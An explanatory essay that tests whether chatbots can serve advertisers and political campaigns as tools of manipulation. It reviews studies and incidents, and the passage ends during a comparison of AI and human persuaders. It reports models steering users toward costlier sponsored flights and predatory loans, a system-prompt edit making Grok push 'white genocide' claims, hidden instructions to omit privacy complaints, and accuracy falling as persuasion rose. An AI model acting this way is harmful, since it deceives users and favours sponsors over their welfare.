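# Chatbots as Tools of Manipulation for Advertisers and Political Campaigns

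## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A generative chatbot is a program that writes its own replies in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned the patterns of language from a vast amount of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. People ask them which laptop to buy, how a tax proposal works and what to do about a quarrel at home, and anyone who can shape the answers may be able to influence people's choices. Advertisers and political campaigns already pay for such influence through other media. The question is whether chatbots offer a new and stronger form of it, and whether advertisers and campaigns are buying it.

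The provider is the company that runs the chatbot. The sponsor is the advertiser, campaign or other party whose interest the influence serves. A provider that uses its chatbot to promote its own products is also the sponsor.

### Rogoff's argument

The claim tested here comes from Zak Rogoff's (2023) essay *Generative AI is Already Catalyzing Disinformation*, published on the policy site Tech Policy Press. Rogoff was then research manager at Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology and telecom companies on their respect for human rights.

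Much of the worry about AI and elections at that time concerned disinformation: somebody uses a model to make false articles or images and then has to get them in front of voters. Reaching the voters is the hard part. According to *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, a sceptical essay on the subject, distribution has always been the bottleneck, and AI has not changed that. Rogoff took the disinformation threat seriously but pointed to a route that needs no distributor. Someone who is asking a chatbot a question, or talking to it out of loneliness, is already reading what it writes. (The person still has to start the conversation, and on a useful subject, which turns out to matter a good deal.)

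Rogoff reasoned that the more data a chatbot has about a person, the better it should be at influencing that person. As evidence, he noted that Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the centre of a 2018 scandal, collected personal data on a massive scale to sway elections, and that Fidesz, then Hungary's governing party, used data that the state had gathered to run public services. These examples clearly show that political actors want such data, but not that it makes their messages work better.

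*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to think that a chatbot differs from a leaflet or a banner ad. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, and over a long series of conversations it can move a person in steps too small to notice. No human reviews most of what chatbots write. These differences are reasons to expect an effect, but they don't measure it.

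Rogoff inferred that some advertisers will exploit any new power to manipulate that chatbots really have, because the industry took up earlier digital media quickly. His argument does not require most advertisers to behave badly. Political buyers follow because the same online platforms carry both kinds of advertising and similar data can target both, so campaigns can also use a tool built to sell products. Politicians such as Hungary's Viktor Orbán, Rogoff wrote, were "almost certainly waiting for this tech with their wallets open".

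He imagined the danger growing in three stages, starting from a real product, the My AI chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat:

1. **Drawing out information.** Snapchat already harvested what users told My AI for later use in targeted advertising, and Rogoff thought most users did not know it. A provider under pressure to earn more could steer conversations so that people reveal more than they otherwise would. Rogoff added that nobody outside could be certain this was not happening, which is a suspicion and not a finding.
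2. **Pushing a product.** The chatbot steers the user towards a particular purchase, for example of something that another company has paid the provider to promote.
3. **Influencing a life decision.** The aim is now to get someone to join the military, change religion, decide against an abortion or vote for a candidate. Rogoff did not think this would take a whole ideology. Playing on feelings already present, such as a fear of immigrants or a belief in Hell, might be enough.

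He found the existing and planned rules in the European Union and the United States too weak against all of this. The stakes rise at each stage, but nothing in the argument establishes that a chatbot able to persuade people at one stage can also do so at the next. A chatbot that can sell a vacuum cleaner may still be unable to change a vote, so each ability needs its own evidence.

Rogoff acknowledged that no one then had evidence of a chatbot designed mainly to manipulate people, and that all the undisclosed bias discovered so far seemed unintentional. He also acknowledged that such manipulation might not work, at least in the near term. He wanted safeguards anyway because, he argued, regulators had acted too late on social media.

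The remark about unintentional bias is now out of date. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode as an illustration of how a company could steer its users. In October 2026, *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a case in which the steering was written into the system prompt, the standing instructions to a chatbot that the user normally does not see. Not mentioning privacy complaints serves the provider, however, and selling influence to an outside sponsor is a further step.

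### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

People use the word "manipulation" for many kinds of behavior, from lying to sulking, so testing the claim requires clear definitions. Persuasion here means any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning, for example through deception or pressure. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it takes away the person's choice, usually with a threat that leaves no reasonable way to refuse.

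This follows El-Sayed and colleagues, who divide persuasion into manipulation and rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division in its experiments at Google DeepMind.

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot to recommend a vacuum cleaner, and the maker of a $300 model has paid the provider to favour it. If the chatbot truthfully says that the $300 model has a longer warranty than a $180 one, it is using rational persuasion, because she can check that reason and weigh it. If it falsely says that the cheaper model overheats, it is manipulating her by deception. If it says nothing false but keeps bringing up what visitors must think of her carpets after she has declined, it is manipulating her by pressure. If it refuses to cancel an earlier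 order until she buys the $300 model, it is using coercion.

The same distinctions apply when a voter asks a chatbot about two candidates for mayor. Accurately describing how each candidate voted on his bus route is rational persuasion. Hinting without basis that one of them is under investigation is deception. Dwelling on burglaries until he is too frightened to think about anything else is manipulation, even if every burglary happened. Threatening to send his private messages to his employer unless he votes a certain way is coercion.

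A definition of manipulation that covered only deception would miss some appeals to fear. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion while a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater would start a war. Writers on the subject often treat the advertisement as a model of manipulation, but Noggle finds it difficult to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Noggle also lists redrawing electoral districts to weaken an opponent as manipulation, but the definition here leaves it out because nobody communicates anything to the voter.

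Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. One influential version of the first equates manipulation with hidden influence. This fits a chatbot with a secret sponsor but not nagging or guilt trips, which the target usually recognizes. The trickery account also leaves out nagging, and the pressure account leaves out lies told without pressure. The working definition joins the accounts with "or", so it covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), some philosophers class deception as a kind of manipulation, while others class manipulation as a kind of deception.

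The practical difficulty with sponsored chatbots is that they can make true statements while hiding the motive. Suppose the shopper hears only about the warranty and believes the advice is impartial. Every sentence is accurate, but she is wrong about why she is reading it, and the selection of facts can mislead her as much as a false statement would. According to some accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, influence is manipulative because its motive is concealed. Real conversations also mix the types. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence but also shames the client's body.

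Whether a chatbot manipulates people is a separate question from how strongly it influences them, since a manipulative chatbot could have little effect and an honest one could be very effective. The same distinction applies to advertising. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith described it as "the manipulation of consumer desire", while Michael Phillips, reviewing a large body of evidence in 1997, concluded that some advertising does manipulate but that its critics vastly overestimate its power.

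### How researchers measure influence

The usual tool is the survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a survey and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that researchers can therefore read the difference between groups as the effect of the treatment plus random noise. The group that does not get the treatment is the control group.

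Akbulut and colleagues had participants rate a belief from 0 to 100, discuss the topic with a chatbot for at least five exchanges, and rate the belief again. The control group read information cards that were also one-sided, so the comparison measures how much more the chatbot changed beliefs than one-sided reading did. Velez and colleagues had their control group talk with a chatbot about impressions of autumn, so their comparison measures the whole effect of the persuasive conversation. The same chatbot would probably appear less persuasive under the first method.

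In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 10,000 residents of a city that will vote on a new tram line. They randomly assign half to a chatbot that argues for the tram and half to one that talks about gardening.

| Group | Average support before (0–100) | Average support after (0–100) | Would vote yes, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram conversation | 50 | 58 | 55% |
| Gardening conversation | 50 | 52 | 51% |

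Support rose by 8 points among those who discussed the tram. It also rose by 2 points among the gardeners, perhaps because answering questions about the tram made them think about it. The effect of the persuasion is the difference, 6 points. The effect on the vote is 55 minus 51, or 4 percentage points, which amounts to 200 extra yes votes among the 5,000 people treated. Studies report both kinds of figure as "points", but they are not interchangeable. A percentage-point change also differs from a percentage change, since going from 51 to 55 is a rise of 4 percentage points but of about 8 percent.

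Other studies use five-point scales or ask different questions. To compare results, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the SD in the tram survey is 24, the 6-point effect is 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the control group to above about 60 percent of it.

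Chance alone would produce some difference between the groups. With 5,000 people in each group, the plausible range around the 4-point voting effect runs from about 2 to 6 points. With 1,000 in each, it would run from slightly below zero to about 8, so the researchers could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect.

A survey experiment can only measure what happens once a conversation takes place, and the researchers make sure that it does. EGAP warns that such findings may not carry over to the real world. It cites a study by Taylor Boas and colleagues in which information about corrupt politicians affected voters very differently in a survey experiment and a field experiment in the same setting. A field experiment is a randomised study that runs while people go about their ordinary activity.

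Velez and colleagues tested both designs in one study of 3,160 people about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that practised stealth persuasion, meaning that it steered users without telling them, in conversations they had begun for other reasons. This moved their views by 0.034 SD. Another group had a single conversation of overt persuasion, openly aimed at changing their minds, during the closing survey. This moved their views by 0.36 SD. When the researchers recast one survey question as a vote, the effect was 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion and 21 for overt persuasion.

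The gap is about tenfold in standard deviations and about twentyfold in votes. One unit can't be converted to the other at a fixed rate, because a small shift in opinion changes a vote only for people already near the line between no and yes. The 1-point figure is very imprecise, with a range from −1.6 to 3.7. The setting was only partly natural, since the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

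None of these numbers separates manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have changed position in response to a trick or a good point. Finding manipulation requires examining what the chatbot wrote, and they count manipulative cues separately from changes of position.

### Four conditions

Rogoff's claim has the form of an "if": if chatbots bring a new power to manipulate, then buyers will come. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, show how to take the "if" apart. Borrowing from the political scientist John Zaller, they note that a voter must receive a message before accepting it, and that most research on chatbots had examined only acceptance. They then add what it costs to reach each person. With the sponsor's control over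 the chatbot put in front, this gives four conditions, each open to a test of its own:

1. **A sponsor can steer the chatbot.** A campaign that runs its own chatbot simply writes the instructions. An advertiser on somebody else's chatbot depends on the provider and on how the model handles a conflict of interest; most of the models that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested put the company's incentives above the user's welfare in many such conflicts.
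2. **The conversation changes minds.** Survey experiments are well suited to this, provided they have a proper control group and measure changed beliefs or choices. Asking people whether a message seems persuasive is a poor substitute, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, such ratings rarely match a message's actual effect.
3. **Enough people have such conversations.** This takes field experiments and records of ordinary use.
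4. **Buyers find it worth paying for.** Here the evidence is what advertisers and campaigns spend, and what the same money would get them elsewhere.

The middle two conditions multiply. If the tram chatbot shifts 4 voters in every 100 it talks to, but only one resident in ten talks to it, the citywide result moves by 0.4 percentage points. If each conversation costs the campaign $2, every extra vote costs $2 ÷ 0.04 = $50. That is a good price if television ads cost $100 per vote, but not if volunteer canvassing costs $30, so "new" in Rogoff's claim has to mean better than what buyers already have.

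The last condition can also be met without the others, and the others without it. Advertisers may pay for chatbot influence that doesn't work because they believe a sales pitch or fear missing out, and campaigns may avoid a method that works because voters would punish them for using it. Spending therefore reflects buyers' beliefs and incentives, and is only weak evidence of how well chatbot influence works.

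## How a sponsor's aim gets into a chatbot's answers

A chatbot's reply depends on how the provider trained the model, the instructions that come before the user's first message, and any web pages or product data the chatbot looks up. The provider can also put an ad next to the reply. A sponsor can try to use any of these routes, which differ in whose agreement the sponsor needs and how much the user can notice. In the table, an operator is a business that runs its own service on a provider's model, such as a travel agency with a booking assistant.

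| Entry point | Who controls it | What the user sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider or the operator | Only the replies | The model ignores the instruction, or follows it where it makes no sense |
| Post-training | The provider | Only the replies | The new habit spreads to other topics, and removing it takes more training |
| Web sources | Whoever writes the pages, though the provider's search picks among them | The reply, often with links | The search never picks the sponsor's page |
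| Promotion inside the answer | The provider or the operator | One continuous text, with or without a disclosure | The praise is false, or the user notices it and distrusts the rest |
| Ad beside the answer | The provider's ad system, using the advertiser's material and bid | A labelled ad | The ad has nothing to do with the conversation |
| Sponsored agent | The advertiser, within the provider's rules | A separate, labelled conversation | Nobody clicks, or the agent gets the product wrong |

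The rows overlap a little, because promotion inside an answer usually starts as an instruction in the system prompt.

### Instructions and training

The system prompt is the easiest place to insert a sponsor's aim. The model receives one long text, with these standing instructions first and the conversation after them, and writes a continuation. An operator selling household goods could add a line telling the model to mention the $300 vacuum cleaner first whenever somebody asks about vacuum cleaners. The line takes a minute to write and applies to every later conversation. Unlike a rule in an ordinary program, though, the same line may produce a passing mention in one conversation, a sales pitch in another and nothing in a third.

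In May 2025, Grok posted off-topic replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI, the company that runs Grok, blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt that directed the chatbot to give a particular answer on a political topic. Because Grok answers in public on the social network X, anyone could see the replies and tell that something was wrong without using statistics.

A more careful sponsor would limit the instruction to relevant questions and ask for only a slight tilt. A shopper who is told to buy the $300 model can't see what the chatbot would have recommended without the instruction. To catch the tilt, somebody would have to read the prompt or ask the chatbot the same question many times with and without the instruction. Omissions are even harder to spot. WhatsApp's chatbot had an instruction to leave out privacy complaints, and an instruction like that produces no odd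 sentence for a user to notice. The Grok case shows how quickly one edit can reach a chatbot's whole audience, but it is weak evidence of how often such edits are discovered, because the crude ones are the ones that make the news.

Post-training works more slowly. The provider scores the model's replies and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If replies that favoured a brand scored higher, the preference would become part of the model itself. There would be no written instruction to leak, and operators who built on the model would inherit the preference without knowing it. This method is clumsy for selling advertising because campaigns start and stop within weeks, and a provider can't retrain its model for each one or be sure that a preference for one vacuum cleaner won't affect answers on other subjects. Post-training is better suited to a provider's own lasting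 interests, and no advertiser is publicly known to have paid to influence it.

### Whether models go along with it

An instruction to favour a sponsor is only useful if the model follows it when doing so is against the user's interests. Wu and colleagues tested this on 23 models. In one scenario, a user wants a flight and can choose between a cheaper one without a sponsor and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time.

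According to a summary by the marketing blog Goodie, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83 percent of the time, Qwen 3 Next 70 percent, GPT-5.1 about 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 percent. An adviser with no sponsor would have hardly any reason to recommend the more expensive of two otherwise similar flights, so even 28 percent is a good deal of steering. Goodie also notes that the instruction was only a soft suggestion. A firm order would probably make the models recommend the sponsored flight more often.

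A model's rank on the flight question doesn't reliably predict how it behaves elsewhere. Wu and colleagues drew on linguistics and advertising regulation to classify the ways a company's interest can conflict with a user's, and they tested several of them. GPT-5.1 ranked in the middle on flights, but it brought up sponsored options that disrupted the user's purchase 94 percent of the time, according to Feedbagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* (2026).

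These scenarios are constructed. The researchers wrote the sponsor's instruction, nobody bought a ticket, and a differently worded prompt could change the percentages. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models. People may also disagree about what the models did wrong. A travel agent who promotes the agency's preferred airline is doing an ordinary job, and an operator may reasonably expect its assistant to do the same. This becomes a problem when the user believes the advice is impartial. The result is still fairly strong evidence for the first of the four conditions, that a sponsor can steer the chatbot, because a mild hint was enough on most of these models.

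*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested a more harmful case, in which the user is in financial distress and the sponsored product is predatory. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the product in 200 trials out of 200, and ten open-source models did so in 958 out of 1,000. The paper concludes that the 2025–2026 generation of chat models does not refuse to promote such products by default, but that is too broad for OpenAI at least, since the two OpenAI models tested date from 2023 and 2024. The results do show that a model can be capable of a helpful conversation about money troubles and still routinely fail to protect the user from the sponsor.

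### Promotion written into the answer

A provider could sell ads inside a chatbot's answers without making the chatbot noticeably worse. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ads that Talk Back*, prompted a chatbot to slip personalised ads into its replies and found that its performance fell by roughly 2 percent on certain benchmarks.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) looked closely at what the promotion consists of. Its chatbots discussed books, some of them sponsored. In one condition the model had no instruction to persuade, and it described sponsored and other books in much the same language. With an instruction to persuade, the differences were large:

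- Sponsored books got superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often than the others.
- Caveats and warnings went to the other books 55 points more often.
- The other books also got flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often.
- Outright false claims were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

The model also wrote longer descriptions of sponsored books, by 67 words in the basic version of the persuasion condition. Occasionally it used the disclosure to promote the book, by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

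Few of the individual sentences in these answers are lies. The slant comes mostly from what the answers emphasize, and a reader who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with.

The large services mostly sell more conventional advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records that Google can show ads above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. These are Google's existing search and shopping ads, ranked by its existing auction. Showing one in the middle of an answer is different from having the model write praise for a product into the answer itself.

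### Sources the chatbot looks up

A sponsor can also influence a chatbot's answer without a deal with the provider. Many chatbots search the web before replying. Software adds text from the search results to what the model reads, and the model draws on all of it to write its answer. The vacuum maker can therefore publish a buying guide that favours its own machine and hope that the search finds it.

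Sponsors have an easier way to influence shopping answers. According to OpenAI's documentation for merchants, ChatGPT can draw on product feeds, which are structured catalogues that merchants supply, as well as on retail and public web sources. A catalogue of prices and sizes can make an answer more accurate, but the merchant who wrote it has an interest in the sale. Supplying a feed is not the same as buying a placement, and the provider doesn't count it as advertising, so a promise that ads do not influence answers doesn't cover this material.

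A sponsor's message could also reach a model through outside tools. A model can request live information, such as stock levels, from a server, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In principle, the server could return a sales message along with the facts the model asked for. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies MCP servers that serve ads.

Political actors can use the web route just as well, and some politicians have tried to change what chatbots say about the issues they care about. But the sponsor lacks control over this route, because the provider can change its search overnight, rivals publish their own buying guides, and a user who follows the link may recognise the manufacturer's site.

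### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI sells labelled ads below ChatGPT's replies. It published an account of the machinery on OpenAI's *Engineering* page on 21 October 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarised it the next day. An ad gets chosen roughly as follows:

1. **Reading the conversation.** The ad system turns the context into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings.
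2. **Searching the ads.** It looks for ads whose numbers lie near those of the conversation. The search is approximate, which is faster than comparing the conversation with every ad.
3. **Nominating candidates.** A language model with post-training for this job interprets the chat and puts forward ads that might fit. It follows what the user wants over several turns, as Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, notes, so "something cheaper" in the fourth message still counts as a question about vacuum cleaners.
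4. **Filtering.** Separate checks cover eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Others apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates.
5. **Auction.** An auction tool decides the placement and the price. The language model does not.
6. **Last check.** The system can still drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

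The system chooses ads using the current chat and, if the user has left personalisation on, past chats and past interactions with ads. The advertiser supplies a headline, a description, an image and a landing page. It can also add "context hints", which OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes as notes on the conversations, topics or keywords where the product may be relevant. The hints guide the matching but don't guarantee a place in a given conversation. Agencies can manage budgets and bids for their clients, but OpenAI's system makes all the delivery decisions, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) describes a feature that lets OpenAI modify headlines and translate text to make an ad more relevant.

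OpenAI calls its auction a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. "Second-price" means that the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, rather than its full bid. "Relevance-weighted" means that an ad's fit with the conversation counts along with the bid. The help page does not give the formula, so the example below uses invented numbers and multiplies the bid by the fit. The shopper has asked how to get dog hair out of a carpet, and three ads are competing.

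| Ad | Bid per click | Relevance (0–1) | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | $5.00 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Carpet-cleaning service | $4.00 | 0.4 | 1.60 |
| Vacuum cleaner | $3.00 | 0.6 | 1.80 |

If only the bids counted, the credit card would win and pay $4.00 per click, the amount of the second-highest bid. When relevance also counts, the vacuum cleaner wins. Its maker has to keep the ad's score above 1.60 and so pays 1.60 ÷ 0.6, or about $2.67.

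The provider may well earn more by taking the lower bid. Suppose relevance tracks how often people click, and the credit card ad gets 2 clicks per hundred showings while the vacuum cleaner ad gets 6. A hundred showings then bring in $8 from the credit card and about $16 from the vacuum cleaner. But an ad can be relevant in this sense and still be bad for the user. When somebody writes that the rent is due on Friday, an ad for a high-interest loan is highly relevant, and only the policy filters can block it.

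The matching also makes ordinary errors, such as placing ads on irrelevant topics. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (August 2026) reported that the system found places for ads and produced clicks at a reasonable rate, but that the problems began after the click. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has started testing units that show more than one advertiser when several ads qualify.

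### How far the ads stay apart from the answers

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers because the advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that writes the replies. This separation also means that the answer still arrives on time if the ad system fails. In the vacuum example, the model that advises on dog hair never receives the $3.00 bid. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that advertisers cannot see users' chats and learn only totals, such as views and clicks. It also bars ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics, so campaigns cannot advertise in the conversations where they would most like to appear.

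If the account is accurate, this design blocks the kind of steering that Wu and colleagues tested, because no instruction about the sponsor reaches the answering model. Outsiders can see that the ad carries a label and sits below the reply, but they can't inspect the code. Even when separate code handles the ads, a company that earns money from shopping conversations has a reason to train its chatbot to have more of them, and it could do that without showing the model any ads. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and there is no evidence that it has trained its chatbot to encourage shopping conversations.

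Information does flow from the chat to the ad system. The advertiser doesn't see the conversation, but it gets a website visitor whose interest OpenAI has already worked out.

### Sponsored agents

Since September 2026, OpenAI has been testing Sponsored Agents with selected advertisers in the United States. OpenAI introduced the format in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. It lets a person who clicks an ad in ChatGPT start talking with a chatbot that represents the business.

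MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described the set-up as it appeared in OpenAI's Ads Manager, where advertisers build campaigns. First, ChatGPT crawls the company's website and writes a business profile with common customer questions, support information and general background. The advertiser then adds custom instructions and connects a product feed, MCP tools for live information about the business, and forms that collect potential customers' details. Finally, the advertiser launches a campaign whose ads lead to the agent instead of a web page. The technology appeared to be the same as in custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users can configure themselves.

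A shopper reading ChatGPT's advice on dog hair might see an ad for the $300 vacuum cleaner below it. If she clicked, a labelled conversation would open in which she could say that she has two dogs and a small flat, ask whether the filter is washable, and follow a link to the maker's site. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026), OpenAI calls this conversation "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers" and separate from the one she began.

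The sponsor's instructions are again in the prompt, much as in the flight experiment, but now a label shows the user whose agent she is talking to. The label doesn't show the agent's instructions, so she can't tell from it whether the agent will admit that the $180 model would do for a small flat. The format also lets the advertiser learn more about individual users. An ordinary ChatGPT ad gives it totals, whereas a form inside the conversation can collect a name and phone number from someone who has just described her home. Rogoff's first stage was a chatbot that draws out information for advertisers. A sponsored agent can do a version of that openly, if the user chooses to click and fill in the form.

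## What makes a conversation with a chatbot persuasive

A sponsor who gets an instruction into a chatbot still needs the conversation to change the user's mind. Experiments mostly suggest that chatbots persuade best when they supply a lot of apparently factual material very quickly. Rogoff had expected personal data to account for much of their persuasiveness, but it added little in the largest test. Most of the evidence concerns opinions on public policy, so it is still unclear how well the same methods would sell products or win support for candidates.

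### Size, training, instructions and data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive, conducted with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue one side, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average. The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

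Part of this effect comes from the back-and-forth. Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Conversation moved people 2.9 points more than the written message for GPT-4o (41 percent more) and 3.6 points more for GPT-4.5 (52 percent more). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear benefit from interaction in the United States, but its studies were smaller and so more likely to miss a gain of this size.

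The researchers then looked at the size of the model, its post-training, its instructions and what it knew about the person.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
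| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of one simply to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The rows come from different models and comparisons, so they can't simply be added together.

When the researchers gave a set of open-source models identical training in conversation, persuasion rose steadily with model size. This pattern did not hold among commercial models. The newer GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are both thought to be much larger. The older GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than the newer one. The two versions are probably the same size, so the difference must come from something OpenAI changed in post-training, and outsiders can't see what it was.

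The researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. One method had the model imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, and this produced no detectable gain. The other used a reward model, a second model that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it expected to work best. (The paper counts this as post-training, although the chatbot's own model can stay exactly as it was.)

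The paper's headline figure for post-training is a gain of up to 51 percent. The closest match in its detailed results is Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-source model that rose from about 6 points to about 9 with the reward model, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. The percentage is large partly because the model started low. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from.

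The researchers wrote eight versions of the system prompt. The plainest, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.3 points. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, 27 percent more. Some techniques with a good reputation among human campaigners did worse than the plain prompt, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (first drawing out the other person's views and listening).

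### Why facts in quantity work

The researchers suspected that the successful prompt worked by adding more facts to the conversation. They used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable claim, 466,769 in all, and had professional fact-checkers review a sample. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

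The reward model's choices also fit this explanation. It was trained only to predict changes of opinion, yet with the open-source models it tended to pick replies with more claims. It added fewer claims and less persuasion to the commercial models' replies.

This is good but inconclusive evidence that the number of claims matters. The researchers assigned prompts at random and then counted the claims in the replies, so the facts-and-evidence prompt may also have changed the replies' tone or organisation. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between conditions, which is a lot for one factor.

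It's also unclear why more claims persuade. Suppose a chatbot argues for the tram line in the earlier example. Each fact about fares, jobs or traffic might add a little to the case. Alternatively, most of the facts might have no effect, but a longer list is more likely to include the one this voter cares about, such as how loud the tram will be at night. A third possibility is that the voter doesn't weigh the facts and assumes that a long list means a strong case. The first two are ordinary ways of being convinced by an argument, but the third is closer to manipulation because the list would work just as well if its contents were poor.

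### Why accuracy fell

Most of the claims were accurate. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search score each one from 0 to 100, and 81 percent scored above 50. But accuracy usually dropped when persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 78 percent of the time under the other prompts and 62 percent under the facts-and-evidence prompt. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version.

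The models' false claims do not seem to explain why they were persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive (the estimate was slightly lower). Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of producing so many claims. Perhaps a model uses up the well-established facts about a subject and then, because it has been told to supply more, adds claims that only sound right, but nobody has shown that this is what happens.

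The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may also be avoidable. Training the open-source models to imitate the successful conversations made them more accurate by 4.9 percentage points without measurably changing how persuasive they were. A sponsor who wanted an honest persuader could build on this method.

A sponsor who cared only about persuading people would get conversations with more inaccurate claims. The researchers used the data from all their conditions to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Each contained 22 claims, of which about 30 percent were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

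### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A 10-point effect is hard to judge without knowing what a good human persuader would achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged messages with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. Participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a person, whereas the user of a labelled sponsored agent would know. The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to use the facts-and-evidence strategy from the earlier research.

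| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

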